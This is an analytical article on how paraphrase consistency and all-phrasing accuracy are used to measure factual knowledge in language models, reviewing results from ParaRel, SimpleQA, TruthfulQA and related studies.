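Hagström and colleagues found that 12 of their 30 relations have candidate answers that overlap in meaning. The list of birthplaces contains both Glasgow and Scotland, and the list of fields of work contains both biology and science. Suppose the key lists Glasgow as someone's birthplace, and a model answers Glasgow to one phrasing and Scotland to the other seven. Its knowledgeable consistency for that fact is 75% and its strict score is 0%, as in the worst case above. Yet none of its answers is false. Elazar and colleagues note that a city and its country don't contradict each other as birthplaces, but a test that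 requires identical answers counts them as a disagreement.

Errors in the answer key can be common. Yang and colleagues checked 50 answers about official languages that their test had marked wrong. In 21 of them, the model had given a plausible answer for a place or organisation with several official languages, only one of which was listed in the data. Official languages are an unusually bad case, and Hagström and colleagues dropped that relation because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates, but they kept the 12 overlapping relations. BERT-large's overall consistency was 51% on those 12 and 67% on the other 18, but the paper doesn't give separate strict scores for the two groups. Some of the 7-point gap may therefore come from answers that were more or less specific than the key, rather than false. If so, knowledgeable consistency overstates truthfulness by less than it overstates how often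 a model agrees on the listed answer.

### Newer models

No later study appears to report the strict score for newer models, although several measure something close to it.

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that includes many questions about common misconceptions. In one example, a known fact of the doubtful kind, the model correctly answered January to "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" but answered July to "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?" Human labellers judged 49.9% of the model's answers correct. Both answers were correct in 32.6% of pairs, again counting all pairs rather than only those for known facts. That second figure would have been 49.9% if the model had got each question either right in every wording or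 wrong in every wording, and about 25% if its correct answers had fallen on questions at random. The actual figure is closer to 25%, so a correct answer to one wording was only modest evidence that the model would answer another correctly.

Recent models can still repeat their mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four sets of financial problems and altered each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each type of alteration. Of the 2,014 cases in which a model answered incorrectly, 1,213 (60%) scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. When the alteration was a paraphrase, 68.5% of these consistent errors were the same wrong answer every time. The study doesn't separate known from unknown facts, but the ParaRel rule would count that 68.5% as unknown because no wording drew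 the correct answer. Both the original and strict forms of knowledgeable consistency would therefore exclude them.

Newer models usually answer in free text, which makes the strict score easier to compute than the original. The original score requires someone to decide whether two wrong answers, such as "a Japanese carmaker" and "Toyota", are the same mistake. The strict score needs only the number of correct answers. Faghih and colleagues could have calculated it from the grades they gave to the answers of 13 models, but they instead reported the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording.

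## What changes when every phrasing must give the correct answer?

A model's all-phrasing accuracy is the share of facts it answers correctly under every phrasing. If a fact has twenty phrasings, one wrong answer counts the same as twenty. Elazar and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021 as "Consistent-Acc". Hagström and colleagues call it "Consistent & Accurate", or "C & A", and Faghih and colleagues call it "reliable capability" and write it A_strict.

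All-phrasing accuracy distinguishes the two imaginary models that had equal accuracy and equal overall consistency. The trustworthy model answers every phrasing of fifty facts correctly, so it scores 50%. The misleading model answers at most the original phrasing of each fact correctly, so it scores 0%. Calculating these scores doesn't require sorting the facts into known and unknown. But like the strict score, all-phrasing accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's wrong answers match each other.

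### From one phrasing to all of them

All-phrasing accuracy lies on the same scale as ordinary accuracy and the strict pair score. Take a fact with n phrasings, of which c get the correct answer, and draw k of the phrasings at random without drawing any of them twice. The chance that all k get the correct answer is

C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c,k) is zero if c is smaller than k. Averaging this chance over all facts, known and unknown, gives one score for each value of k. At k = 1 the score is average accuracy over phrasings. At k = 2 it is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct, which within a relation equals strict knowledgeable consistency multiplied by s, the share of known facts. At k = n it is all-phrasing accuracy.

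A companion formula, 1 − C(n−c,k) ÷ C(n,k), gives the chance that at least one of the k phrasings gets the correct answer. At k = n this is any-phrasing accuracy. The five-fact example, with four phrasings per fact, gives these scores:

| Phrasings drawn (k) | At least one correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% |

The 30% for pairs is the strict score of 50% multiplied by the share of facts that are known, 3/5. The 20% comes from fact A alone, because facts B and C each have at least one wrong answer.

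Researchers who test AI agents use the same two formulas. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents on tasks such as customer service, calls them pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. An agent's trials on the same task can differ by chance. Faghih and colleagues, however, made their models answer deterministically, so only a change in wording could change the answer.

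Pass^k also makes tests easier to compare, because the tester chooses k and reports it. A test with 8 trials and another with 20 can both be scored at k = 4. All-phrasing accuracy fixes k at the number of phrasings each fact has.

### Why the number of phrasings matters

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any phrasing correctly, independently of the others. Its all-phrasing accuracy is then 81% for a relation with two phrasings, 59% with five and 12% with twenty, while its pair score is 81% in all three cases. ParaRel contains relations with two phrasings and relations with twenty, so a low all-phrasing accuracy for one relation may only mean that it has more phrasings. Models can still be compared on all-phrasing accuracy if they answer the same phrasings.

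Adding a phrasing can never raise all-phrasing accuracy or lower any-phrasing accuracy, so the gap between them stays the same or grows with each added phrasing, even though the model has not changed.

The independence assumption exaggerates the drop, because real failures cluster on particular facts. BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right on the original template. If each phrasing independently had that chance of success, the model would get fewer than 1% of facts right under all phrasings in a relation with nine, which is about the average number. It actually got 29.5% right under every phrasing. Testing more phrasings still reveals more failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that, for many questions a model first answered correctly, it gets at least one of several paraphrases wrong. More capable models generally fail less often under a single paraphrase, but they still show such failures.

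A single defective phrasing can lower a model's score far more at k = n than at k = 2. If a model answers eight of nine phrasings correctly but always gets the ninth wrong, its average accuracy is 89%, its pair score is 78% and its all-phrasing accuracy is 0%. Hagström and colleagues found awkward phrasings in six ParaRel relations, including "died at" before the name of a city and a template that produces "is France citizen". In those relations, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA gave matching answers to 77% of pairs in which both phrasings were natural, and to 62% of pairs in which one was awkward. When two answers don't match, at least one differs from the key, so the model fails that fact at k = n.

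Whether such failures should count depends on what the score is for. Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should give the same facts even when the phrasing is slightly awkward, and people do type clumsy questions. But if a model gets someone's nationality wrong only when the prompt says "is France citizen", that is little evidence that it lacks the fact.

### Results on ParaRel in 2021 and 2023

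Elazar and colleagues reported all-phrasing accuracy for the same seven models. The last column below is all-phrasing accuracy divided by accuracy on the original template. It shows roughly how much of the original accuracy remains when a model must also answer every other phrasing correctly.

| Model | Original template | Every phrasing | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 27.0% | 59% |
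| BERT-large | 48.1% | 29.5% | 61% |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7% | 29.3% | 60% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 16.4% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 22.5% | 52% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 16.7% | 56% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 23.8% | 57% |
| Most common object | 23.1% | 23.1% | 100% |

BERT-large got nearly half of the facts right on the original template, but fewer than a third when every phrasing had to produce the correct answer. RoBERTa-base was nine points more accurate than ALBERT-base on the original template, but slightly less accurate under this stricter requirement.

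The last row shows the trivial rule that ignores the subject. Its answer never changes, so its accuracy does not drop when every phrasing must be correct, and it beats three of the seven models. All-phrasing accuracy therefore does not rule out answers that are right for bad reasons.

The measure does explain the odd result for the RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. The model trained on a million words or word fragments was more consistent than the one trained on 100 million, but its all-phrasing accuracy was lower (2.8% against 3.7%), so its extra consistency probably came from giving the same wrong answers across phrasings.

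Hagström and colleagues repeated the measurement on their cleaned 30 relations with larger models:

| Model | Original template | Overall consistency | Every phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| T5-base | 39% | 59% | 22% |
| Atlas-base, no passages | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas-large | 81% | 77% | 47% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 70% | 68% | 39% |
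| LLaMA 33B | 75% | 70% | 42% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% |

LLaMA 65B got three quarters of the facts right on the original template, but it gave the correct answer under every phrasing for fewer than half. Access to Wikipedia passages raised Atlas-base's accuracy on the original template by 39 points, but its all-phrasing accuracy by only 18. In every row, all-phrasing accuracy is between 52% and 60% of the original accuracy, and the ratio is highest for BERT-large, a model from 2018. The newer models got more facts right, but no larger a share of their correct answers stayed correct under every phrasing.

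That comparison needs some care because a few bad phrasings would cap every model's score. In these relations the cap might be well below 100%, and it would lower the scores of the most accurate models most.

### Reliable and maximum capability

Faghih and colleagues report the largest set of results for free-text answers. They tested four models from OpenAI, two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family on four benchmarks. The factual questions came from SimpleQA (a sample of 1,129) and TruthfulQA (511), and the mathematical ones from GSM8K (989 school word problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder problems). The newest of the 13 models date from 2025, so the results do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

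GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. A short instruction told it either to change the structure, for instance by reordering clauses, or to adopt a tone such as formal or casual. Each paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

1. It could share less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
2. GPT-4.1 mini had to judge that it asked for exactly the same information.
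3. A separate model trained to detect logical entailment had to find that each version implied the other.

Five people also judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

For the factual questions, four judge models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three judges, including both OpenAI judges, agreed on it. Faghih and colleagues then calculated all-phrasing accuracy and any-phrasing accuracy (A_any), and called the difference the "reliability gap". They interpret the gap as knowledge that a model has but cannot reliably retrieve, and they tried to recover some of it by having models rephrase questions for themselves.

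Their results for seven of the models, in percent, are:

| Model | SimpleQA: every | Original | Any | TruthfulQA: every | Original | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4 | 15.7 | 22.5 | 48.9 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 56.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 29.8 | 52.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.6 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 44.1 | 65.2 | 75.5 |
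| Qwen3 4B | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 16.9 | 35.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 28.8 | 51.0 |

GPT-4.1 has a gap of about 24 points on SimpleQA and 27 on TruthfulQA, where its gap is the narrowest of the 13 models. Qwen3 4B has the widest gap on TruthfulQA, at 46 points. Faghih and colleagues note that the gap tends to be widest for models of middling accuracy. This is partly because a model that gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right has little room for a gap. The Qwen and Llama models have small gaps on SimpleQA for this reason. Llama 3 8B, for example, gets only 6.9% of the questions right under at least one wording.

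GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA in the original wording, but slightly lower when every wording must be answered correctly. One likely reason is that GPT-4o often declines to answer. It did not attempt 55.8% of the original questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, and it may answer one wording of a question but decline another. All-phrasing accuracy counts a refusal as a failure, just like a false answer. Models could not decline on ParaRel, where they had to choose from the candidate set.

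Letting a model reason before answering narrowed the gap on TruthfulQA. For Qwen3 14B, all-phrasing accuracy rose from 41.2% to 64.8% and the gap shrank from 33 points to 14. Some of this improvement could come from an easier set of questions, since the results cover 293 questions with reasoning and 369 without. The sets presumably differ because the judges disagreed about different answers. On SimpleQA, the same model's all-phrasing accuracy stayed at about 1%.

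The paper reports two conflicting sets of all-phrasing scores for the maths benchmarks. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one set gives 70.0% and the other 87.2%. The lower figure fits the other results. For two randomly chosen wordings of a GSM8K problem, GPT-4.1 got one right and the other wrong about 8% of the time. Even when a problem's wordings split evenly between right and wrong, two of them differ only half the time, so at least 15% of the problems must have had mixed results. GPT-4.1 got 96.5% of the problems right under at least one wording, so a score of 87.2% under all wordings would leave only 9.3% mixed. On MATH-500, two scores in the higher set exceed the same model's average accuracy, which is impossible because a model can't get more problems right under every wording than it gets right on average.

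On the lower figures, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded but only 70.0% in every wording. Flawed paraphrases may explain much of that drop. If every disagreement between the human judges and the automatic checks was a bad paraphrase, and bad paraphrases were spread at random, nearly half of the problems with eight paraphrases would have at least one bad one. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from its majority result fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. So bad paraphrases seem to account for a larger share of the apparent instability in strong models, which make few mistakes of their own.

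### Stable accuracy and conflicting labels

Average accuracy hides most of this. Across all models and benchmarks, switching from the original wording to the average over wordings moved accuracy by at most 7.3 points, yet Faghih and colleagues report that up to 47% of question sets received conflicting labels. (A question set is a question together with its paraphrases, and a label is the grade of one answer.)

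GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed when it was scored by majority vote across wordings instead of on the original wording, because the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Of the questions it got right in the original wording, 11.3% were no longer correct, which lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Of the remaining questions, 7.2% became correct, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points. In total, about one question in eleven gained or lost a correct result.

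The headline figure of 47% for Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K is probably too low. A more detailed breakdown in the paper implies about 65%. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it implies about 39%, rather than the headline 30%. The headline results also report conflicting labels in 21% of GPT-4.1's question sets on TruthfulQA. But the model got 85.7% of the questions right under at least one wording and 58.5% under every wording, so at least 27% of the sets must contain both correct and other answers.

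Even the corrected rates understate how often answers change, because the labels record only correctness and two different wrong answers get the same label. For the maths problems, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers. Llama 3 8B's answers to two random wordings of a MATH-500 problem differed in correctness 11% of the time and in value 45% of the time. All-phrasing accuracy avoids this problem because a set of phrasings fails if any answer is wrong.

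Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, build a score directly on correctness. Their "paraphrastic consistency", P_C, is the chance that a model's answers to two paraphrases of a problem are either both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

P_C = average of θ² + (1 − θ)²

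In the five-fact example, both answers are right in 9 of the 30 pairs and both are wrong in 15, so the score is 80%, compared with a pairwise consistency of 60%. The difference comes from fact E, whose six pairs of clashing wrong answers all count as agreement. (The formula itself gives 85%, because squaring θ allows the same phrasing to be drawn twice. With more phrasings the two versions converge.)

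Srikanth and colleagues could reasonably ignore which wrong answer a model gave, because their problems offered only two choices. In some, the model chose which of two events better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end. In others, it judged whether a new piece of information made a conclusion more or less likely. With two options, all wrong answers to a problem are the same, so P_C and pairwise consistency agree. The two measures can differ widely on open questions, where a model can give many different wrong answers.

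Accuracy and P_C together also determine the pair score from the k-of-n scale. A pair that is neither both right nor both wrong has exactly one right answer, so

share of pairs with both answers right = accuracy − (1 − P_C) ÷ 2

For the five facts, this gives 40% − 10% = 30%, as before. On one of the four datasets, a RoBERTa model trained for the task had an accuracy of 84.6% and a P_C of 90.1%. It was therefore right on both paraphrases about 80% of the time, wrong on both about 10% of the time, and right on only one about 10% of the time.

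How good a P_C of 90.1% is depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 84.6% of the time must have a P_C of at least about 74%, the value it would get if every problem had the same share of correct paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues therefore separate the variation in correctness due to phrasing from the variation due to problem difficulty. By their formula, phrasing accounts for about 38% of the variation in this case. A simple word-counting model had a P_C of 100% on the story problems because no paraphrase changed whether it was right, but its accuracy was only 52.4%, close to chance.

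People wrote the 7,782 paraphrases in this test, which cover 1,000 problems. Srikanth and colleagues also compared them with paraphrases written by language models. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases, which stayed closer to the original wording. Some of the human paraphrases also tested slightly more than wording because they added small details, such as replacing "The man got a discount" with a sentence about saving 10% with a coupon. The result still suggests that the machine-written paraphrases used by Faghih and colleagues are an easier test than the rewordings people would produce, and Faghih and colleagues describe their estimates of instability as lower bounds.

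## Does one correct answer show that the model knows the fact?

A fact counts as known if the model answers at least one phrasing of it correctly. But a model can answer correctly without knowing the fact, by guessing or by copying a word from the prompt. It can also have a fact stored and still fail on every phrasing tested, so the fact is labeled unknown. Knowledgeable consistency means little if these labels are often wrong, so it matters how often each kind of error occurs.

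### Guessing from a short list

Suppose a model knows no geography and guesses at random among the five continents that Hagström and colleagues list, once for each of eight phrasings of a fact. The probability that it misses the right continent all eight times is (4/5)⁸, or about 17%. If one correct answer is enough to count a fact as known, the model will be counted as knowing about 83% of the facts.

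The consistency scores follow from this:

1. Two random picks from five candidates match one time in five, so overall consistency is 20%.
2. For an unknown fact, all eight picks fell on the four wrong continents. Two of these picks match one time in four, so unknowledgeable consistency is 25%.
3. Overall consistency is the average of the two scores, weighted by the size of each group. So 20% = 0.83 × knowledgeable consistency + 0.17 × 25%, which makes knowledgeable consistency 19%.

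Real models show the opposite gap, so this kind of guessing can't explain their results. But it can still put facts that the model has not stored into the known group. The table gives the share of facts that a random guesser would be counted as knowing.

| Candidates | 2 phrasings | 8 phrasings | 20 phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 83% | 99% |
| 20 | 10% | 34% | 64% |
| 100 | 2% | 8% | 18% |

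The shares rise from left to right because an extra phrasing can only move facts from unknown to known. Adding phrasings also changes the consistency scores, even though the guesser's method stays the same. With five candidates, its knowledgeable consistency is 11% with two phrasings and 19% with eight.

Lucky guesses can also lower the knowledgeable consistency of a model that reliably recalls what it has stored. Suppose a model has stored half of the continent facts, answers those correctly under all eight phrasings, and guesses at the rest. About 92% of the facts would count as known, and its knowledgeable consistency would be 63%. BERT-large's average of 65% could therefore partly reflect lucky guesses in the known group, and not only unstable recall. However, its unknowledgeable consistency of 48% is far too high for uniform guessing.

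Real models favour some answers and repeat them, so they have fewer separate chances to be right by luck. A rule that always gives the most common object has only one chance per fact, but Elazar and colleagues report that its any-phrasing accuracy is still 23.2%. Nearly a quarter of the facts therefore count as known even though the rule ignores the subject.

### Shortcuts and flawed test items

Hagström and colleagues tested how several flaws in ParaRel affect consistency. Each pair of numbers in the table gives consistency with the flaw, then without it.

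| Flaw | Example | BERT-large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer resembles the subject's name | Nokia N9, made by Nokia | 81% / 55% | 86% / 76% |
| Candidate answers overlap in meaning | Glasgow and Scotland | 51% / 67% | 67% / 74% |
| Correct answer fits the sentence badly | "named after Sun" | 45% / 59% | 43% / 68% |
| One phrasing of the pair is awkward | "died at Edinburgh" | 48% / 72% | 62% / 77% |
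| Both phrasings are awkward | | 32% / 72% | 39% / 77% |

The last row is hard to believe. For LLaMA 65B, the published standard deviation across the six relations is 69 points, which is too large for six percentages between 0% and 100%. Citizenship, one of the six relations, has only one awkward phrasing, so it has no pairs in which both are awkward. If its missing value was averaged in as −100%, the other five relations would average about 67%, and the standard deviation would be close to the published one. In that case, LLaMA 65B is about as consistent when both phrasings are awkward as when only one is.

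These flaws can put facts in either group by mistake. Copying wrongly adds facts to the known group, while overlapping answers can leave a fact in the unknown group even though every answer is true. A model may also avoid "named after Sun" because the sentence needs "the Sun", even if it has stored the fact. The comparisons measure consistency, not how many facts each flaw mislabels.

Hagström and colleagues warn against treating success or failure as a "binary distinction" between stored and missing facts, partly because the models had no way to express uncertainty. The test forced them to choose from a set of candidate answers, so a confident answer and a blind guess look the same. The researchers add that some facts may be harder to recall than others.

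Other researchers have looked for ways to tell recall from shortcuts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) credits Poerner and colleagues with the point that models do well partly because some names make the answer easy to guess. To correct the split, a researcher could apply the test by Cao and colleagues, which hides the subject, to every phrasing and remove a fact from the known group if the right answer still comes first. This would catch answers that depend only on the phrasing, but it would also discard some stored facts whose correct answers are common. It would miss the Nokia case, because hiding the subject also hides the cue.

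Saynova and colleagues divide a model's completions into four kinds: exact recall of a fact, recall through a heuristic such as the sound of a name, guesswork, and ordinary text completion. They found that the important components of the network were in the middle layers for exact recall and in late layers for heuristics and guesswork. The known group therefore probably mixes answers that the model produces in different ways. Sorting these answers by kind would show how much of the group's consistency comes from recall, which the current score doesn't show.

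### The case for counting one success

Elazar and colleagues base their argument mainly on failures. A model gets more than eight chances on average to produce a fact, and if it fails every time, it has probably not stored the fact.

Faghih and colleagues argue in an appendix that even one correct answer is strong evidence that a model has the information, because their models write free text instead of choosing from a list. A model guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. The researchers treat any-phrasing accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows, and add that it doesn't imply reliability.

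This argument holds when the model guesses uniformly among thousands of answers. With a thousand candidates and nine wordings, a guesser would answer correctly at least once on only 0.9% of questions. But a model often narrows the options before it guesses, and if it can narrow them to 20, the figure is 37%. Some questions also have few possible answers, even when the model is free to write anything. In the example from Raj and colleagues about when the Earth is closest to the Sun, a model that picked a month at random would give the correct answer, January, at least once in nine wordings 54% of the time.

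Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader accepted 1% of wrong answers, it would accept at least one of nine wrong answers to the same question about 9% of the time. Faghih and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring several judges to agree.

The SimpleQA results suggest that lucky answers are rare on that benchmark. Qwen3 4B got only 4.3% of the questions right under any wording, so it can't have answered more than 4.3% of them by luck. Other models might guess better or decline less often, but a lucky guess is clearly less likely on SimpleQA's hard, specific questions than when choosing from a list of five continents.

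Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) check this more directly in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. They counted how often four open models produced the target answer for true facts from ParaRel and for false ones from the CounterFact dataset. They also searched for a better prompt for each fact.

| Model | True: one phrasing | True: any phrasing | True: searched prompt | False: any phrasing | False: searched prompt |
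|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 34.4% | 54.8% | 71.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 34.2% | 55.0% | 69.6% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-2 | 9.3% | 18.2% | 47.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

LLaMA 2 gave the target answer under at least one phrasing for 54.8% of the true facts but only 3.3% of the false ones. This supports Faghih and colleagues, although the rate for false facts probably understates how often a model answers correctly by luck. A model that has stored the true answer will usually give it, so it will rarely produce the false target by accident. Lucky answers should be more common for facts the model hasn't stored.

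One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence that the model knows the fact. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 whether statements were correct, it accepted at least one version of 44% of the true facts and 36% of the false ones.

Yin and colleagues' search for prompts is relevant to what Elazar and colleagues infer from a model's failure to answer correctly. Yin and colleagues call a fact "unanswerable" only if no wording gets the correct answer, "prompt-agnostic" if every wording does, and "prompt-sensitive" if only some do. Since nobody can try every wording, they start from an ordinary one and repeatedly adjust the numerical representation of its words to make the correct answer more likely. One penalty discourages changes in meaning, and another keeps the representation close to real words so that the method can turn it back into text.

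The search raised LLaMA 2's share of known facts by another 17 points and GPT-2's by 30. A model may therefore be able to answer correctly on many facts that are labeled unknown when it is tested with a fixed list of phrasings. Using the search to split the facts would move these into the known group and probably lower that group's consistency, because models answer less consistently on unknown facts on average.

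But some of the increase comes from changes in meaning. Human judges found that between 80.5% and 86.2% of the searched prompts kept the original meaning, depending on the model. In one example that Yin and colleagues present as a success, the search changes "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". The correct answer is indigo, and the new prompt reveals that the answer is a dye. Still, the search rarely got models to produce false facts, whereas an older method, AutoPrompt, got LLaMA 2 to produce 88% of them.

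Even an ordinary hint changes which facts count as known. In *Dissecting Paraphrases*, Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) added the type of the answer to simple prompts, as in "Paris is the capital of ___, which is a country". BERT's accuracy on one collection of facts rose from 27.9% to 36.5%. When they put the same kind of information in a short phrase beside the blank, accuracy was 26.3%. They selected each hint by how likely it made the correct answer, which may explain part of the increase.

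Any-phrasing accuracy can therefore underestimate stored knowledge, because another prompt may reveal more, or overestimate it, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. It is more reliable for open questions with many plausible answers than for ParaRel relations with short candidate lists.

### Degrees of knowing

One alternative is to record how often a model succeeds. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four levels of knowledge. They gave Google's PaLM 2-S each question in ten prompts, with the same wording but a different random set of four worked examples before it. For each prompt, they recorded one answer under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, and 16 more with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

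They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a smaller set of questions and tested it on facts outside that set. The last column gives its accuracy when the training questions had the natural mix of levels and training stopped at the best point.

| Level | Rule | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | 67.6% |
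| WeaklyKnown | Only a random sample is ever correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | 1.8% |

The levels predict later performance well, and the result for WeaklyKnown facts shows that one correct answer can be weak evidence of knowledge. In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked the model what kind of work Scott McGrew does. Its answers included journalist, which is correct, but also film director, actor and musician. The model may have had a faint association with the fact, or it may just have been guessing common occupations.

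The level of the facts used in fine-tuning also affects how much the model forgets. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was 55.8% after long fine-tuning on Unknown facts alone, compared with 98.4% after equally long fine-tuning on other HighlyKnown facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same four levels to study this kind of forgetting.

Whether a fact is classed as known depends on which answers count and how many attempts the model gets. In the 2024 study, 64% of the facts are known if a correct randomly sampled answer is enough, but only 47% are if the answer must be greedy, as in ParaRel. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten sets of examples, the model later answered more of the supposedly Unknown facts correctly.

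ParaRel records one answer per phrasing, so its facts can be divided into those a model answers correctly under every phrasing, under some, and under none. For BERT-large, these groups contain 29.5%, 36.2% and 34.3% of the facts. All pairs of answers match in the always-correct group, so about 37% must match in the mixed group to produce the reported knowledgeable consistency of 65.2%. That is lower than the 48.1% for unknown facts. The 37% is a rough estimate because it combines averages over relations, but the mixed group also comes out below the unknown group for the other six models.

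This result is partly arithmetic, because a mixed fact must have at least one clash between a correct answer and a wrong one, while an unknown fact can have none. Even so, it changes how to interpret the 2021 finding. Known facts are more consistent because the group includes facts that the model always gets right, which are perfectly consistent by definition. A single correct answer does not by itself predict that a model's other answers will agree.

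Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above a plausible wrong one, across all such pairs. The model does not have to produce the answer itself. If a question has one correct answer and it outranks three of four wrong ones, the score for that question is 75%. The full definition averages this score over all paraphrases of the question, and the model knows a fact perfectly only if the correct answer ranks higher in every pair under every paraphrase.

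One study compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. It used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the internal scores, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

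For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The one-success rule would label these facts as unknown, and more sampling probably wouldn't help. But ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing one, so a user who simply asks the question may never benefit from this knowledge.

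With this definition, each fact would have a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label, and researchers could compare consistency across that range. The study can't show what they would find, because it used only one wording of each question to save computation.

### Disagreement between tests of missing knowledge

No independent record exists of what a model knows, so researchers can't check the split against the truth. They could compare it with other tests for missing knowledge, but those tests often contradict each other. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six of them on multiple-choice questions:

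- the probability of the model's answer
- the confidence that the model reports when asked
- a classifier that reads the model's internal state
- asking the model whether its answer is correct
- asking whether it needs more information
- adding "none of the above" to the options

Each test classifies the answer to a question as known or unknown to the model. For Mistral 7B, the test based on reported confidence and the one based on "none of the above" agreed on only 7% of a set of commonsense questions and 54% of academic questions. Agreement of 7% is far below the 50% expected from two coin flips. It can arise when one test classifies almost all the answers as known and the other classifies almost none as known.

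The same test can also give different verdicts when the prompt changes slightly. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of accepted and rejected questions before and after a change, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Mistral, the test about further information scored 0.74 when they inserted extra spaces, but 0.04 when they added one worked example. They suggest that the model copied the "No" in the example and so stopped asking for more information.

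Such changes are easy to miss in the usual summary score, which measures how well a test identifies questions the model gets wrong. For the test that asks Mistral to check its own answer, this score was 0.50 both with the original prompts and with small changes such as typos and reordered options. But when only the order of the options changed, the overlap between the sets was just 0.46.

Some of the disagreement comes from poorly chosen cut-offs. Several tests turn a confidence score into a verdict by comparing it with a cut-off, and the standard procedure sometimes produced cut-offs as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the unreasonable ones with 0.5 for the reported-confidence test on the commonsense questions, the overlap after reordering the options rose from 0.05 to 0.48.

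## How consistent are models when they are wrong?

A model answers every phrasing of an unknown fact incorrectly, so high unknowledgeable consistency means that it keeps repeating the same falsehoods, except when an answer is true but missing from the answer key. With nine phrasings, a model would score 50% on an unknown fact if it gave one wrong answer six times and another three times. It could also average 50% across unknown facts by giving the same answer to every phrasing for half of them and a different answer to each phrasing for the other half.

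Hagström and colleagues report these scores for unknown facts:

| Model | Unknowledgeable consistency |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45% |
| BERT-large | 47% |
| T5-base | 52% |
| Atlas-base, no passages | 51% |
| Atlas-base | 59% |
| Atlas-large | 61% |
| LLaMA 7B | 48% |
| LLaMA 13B | 50% |
| LLaMA 33B | 50% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50% |

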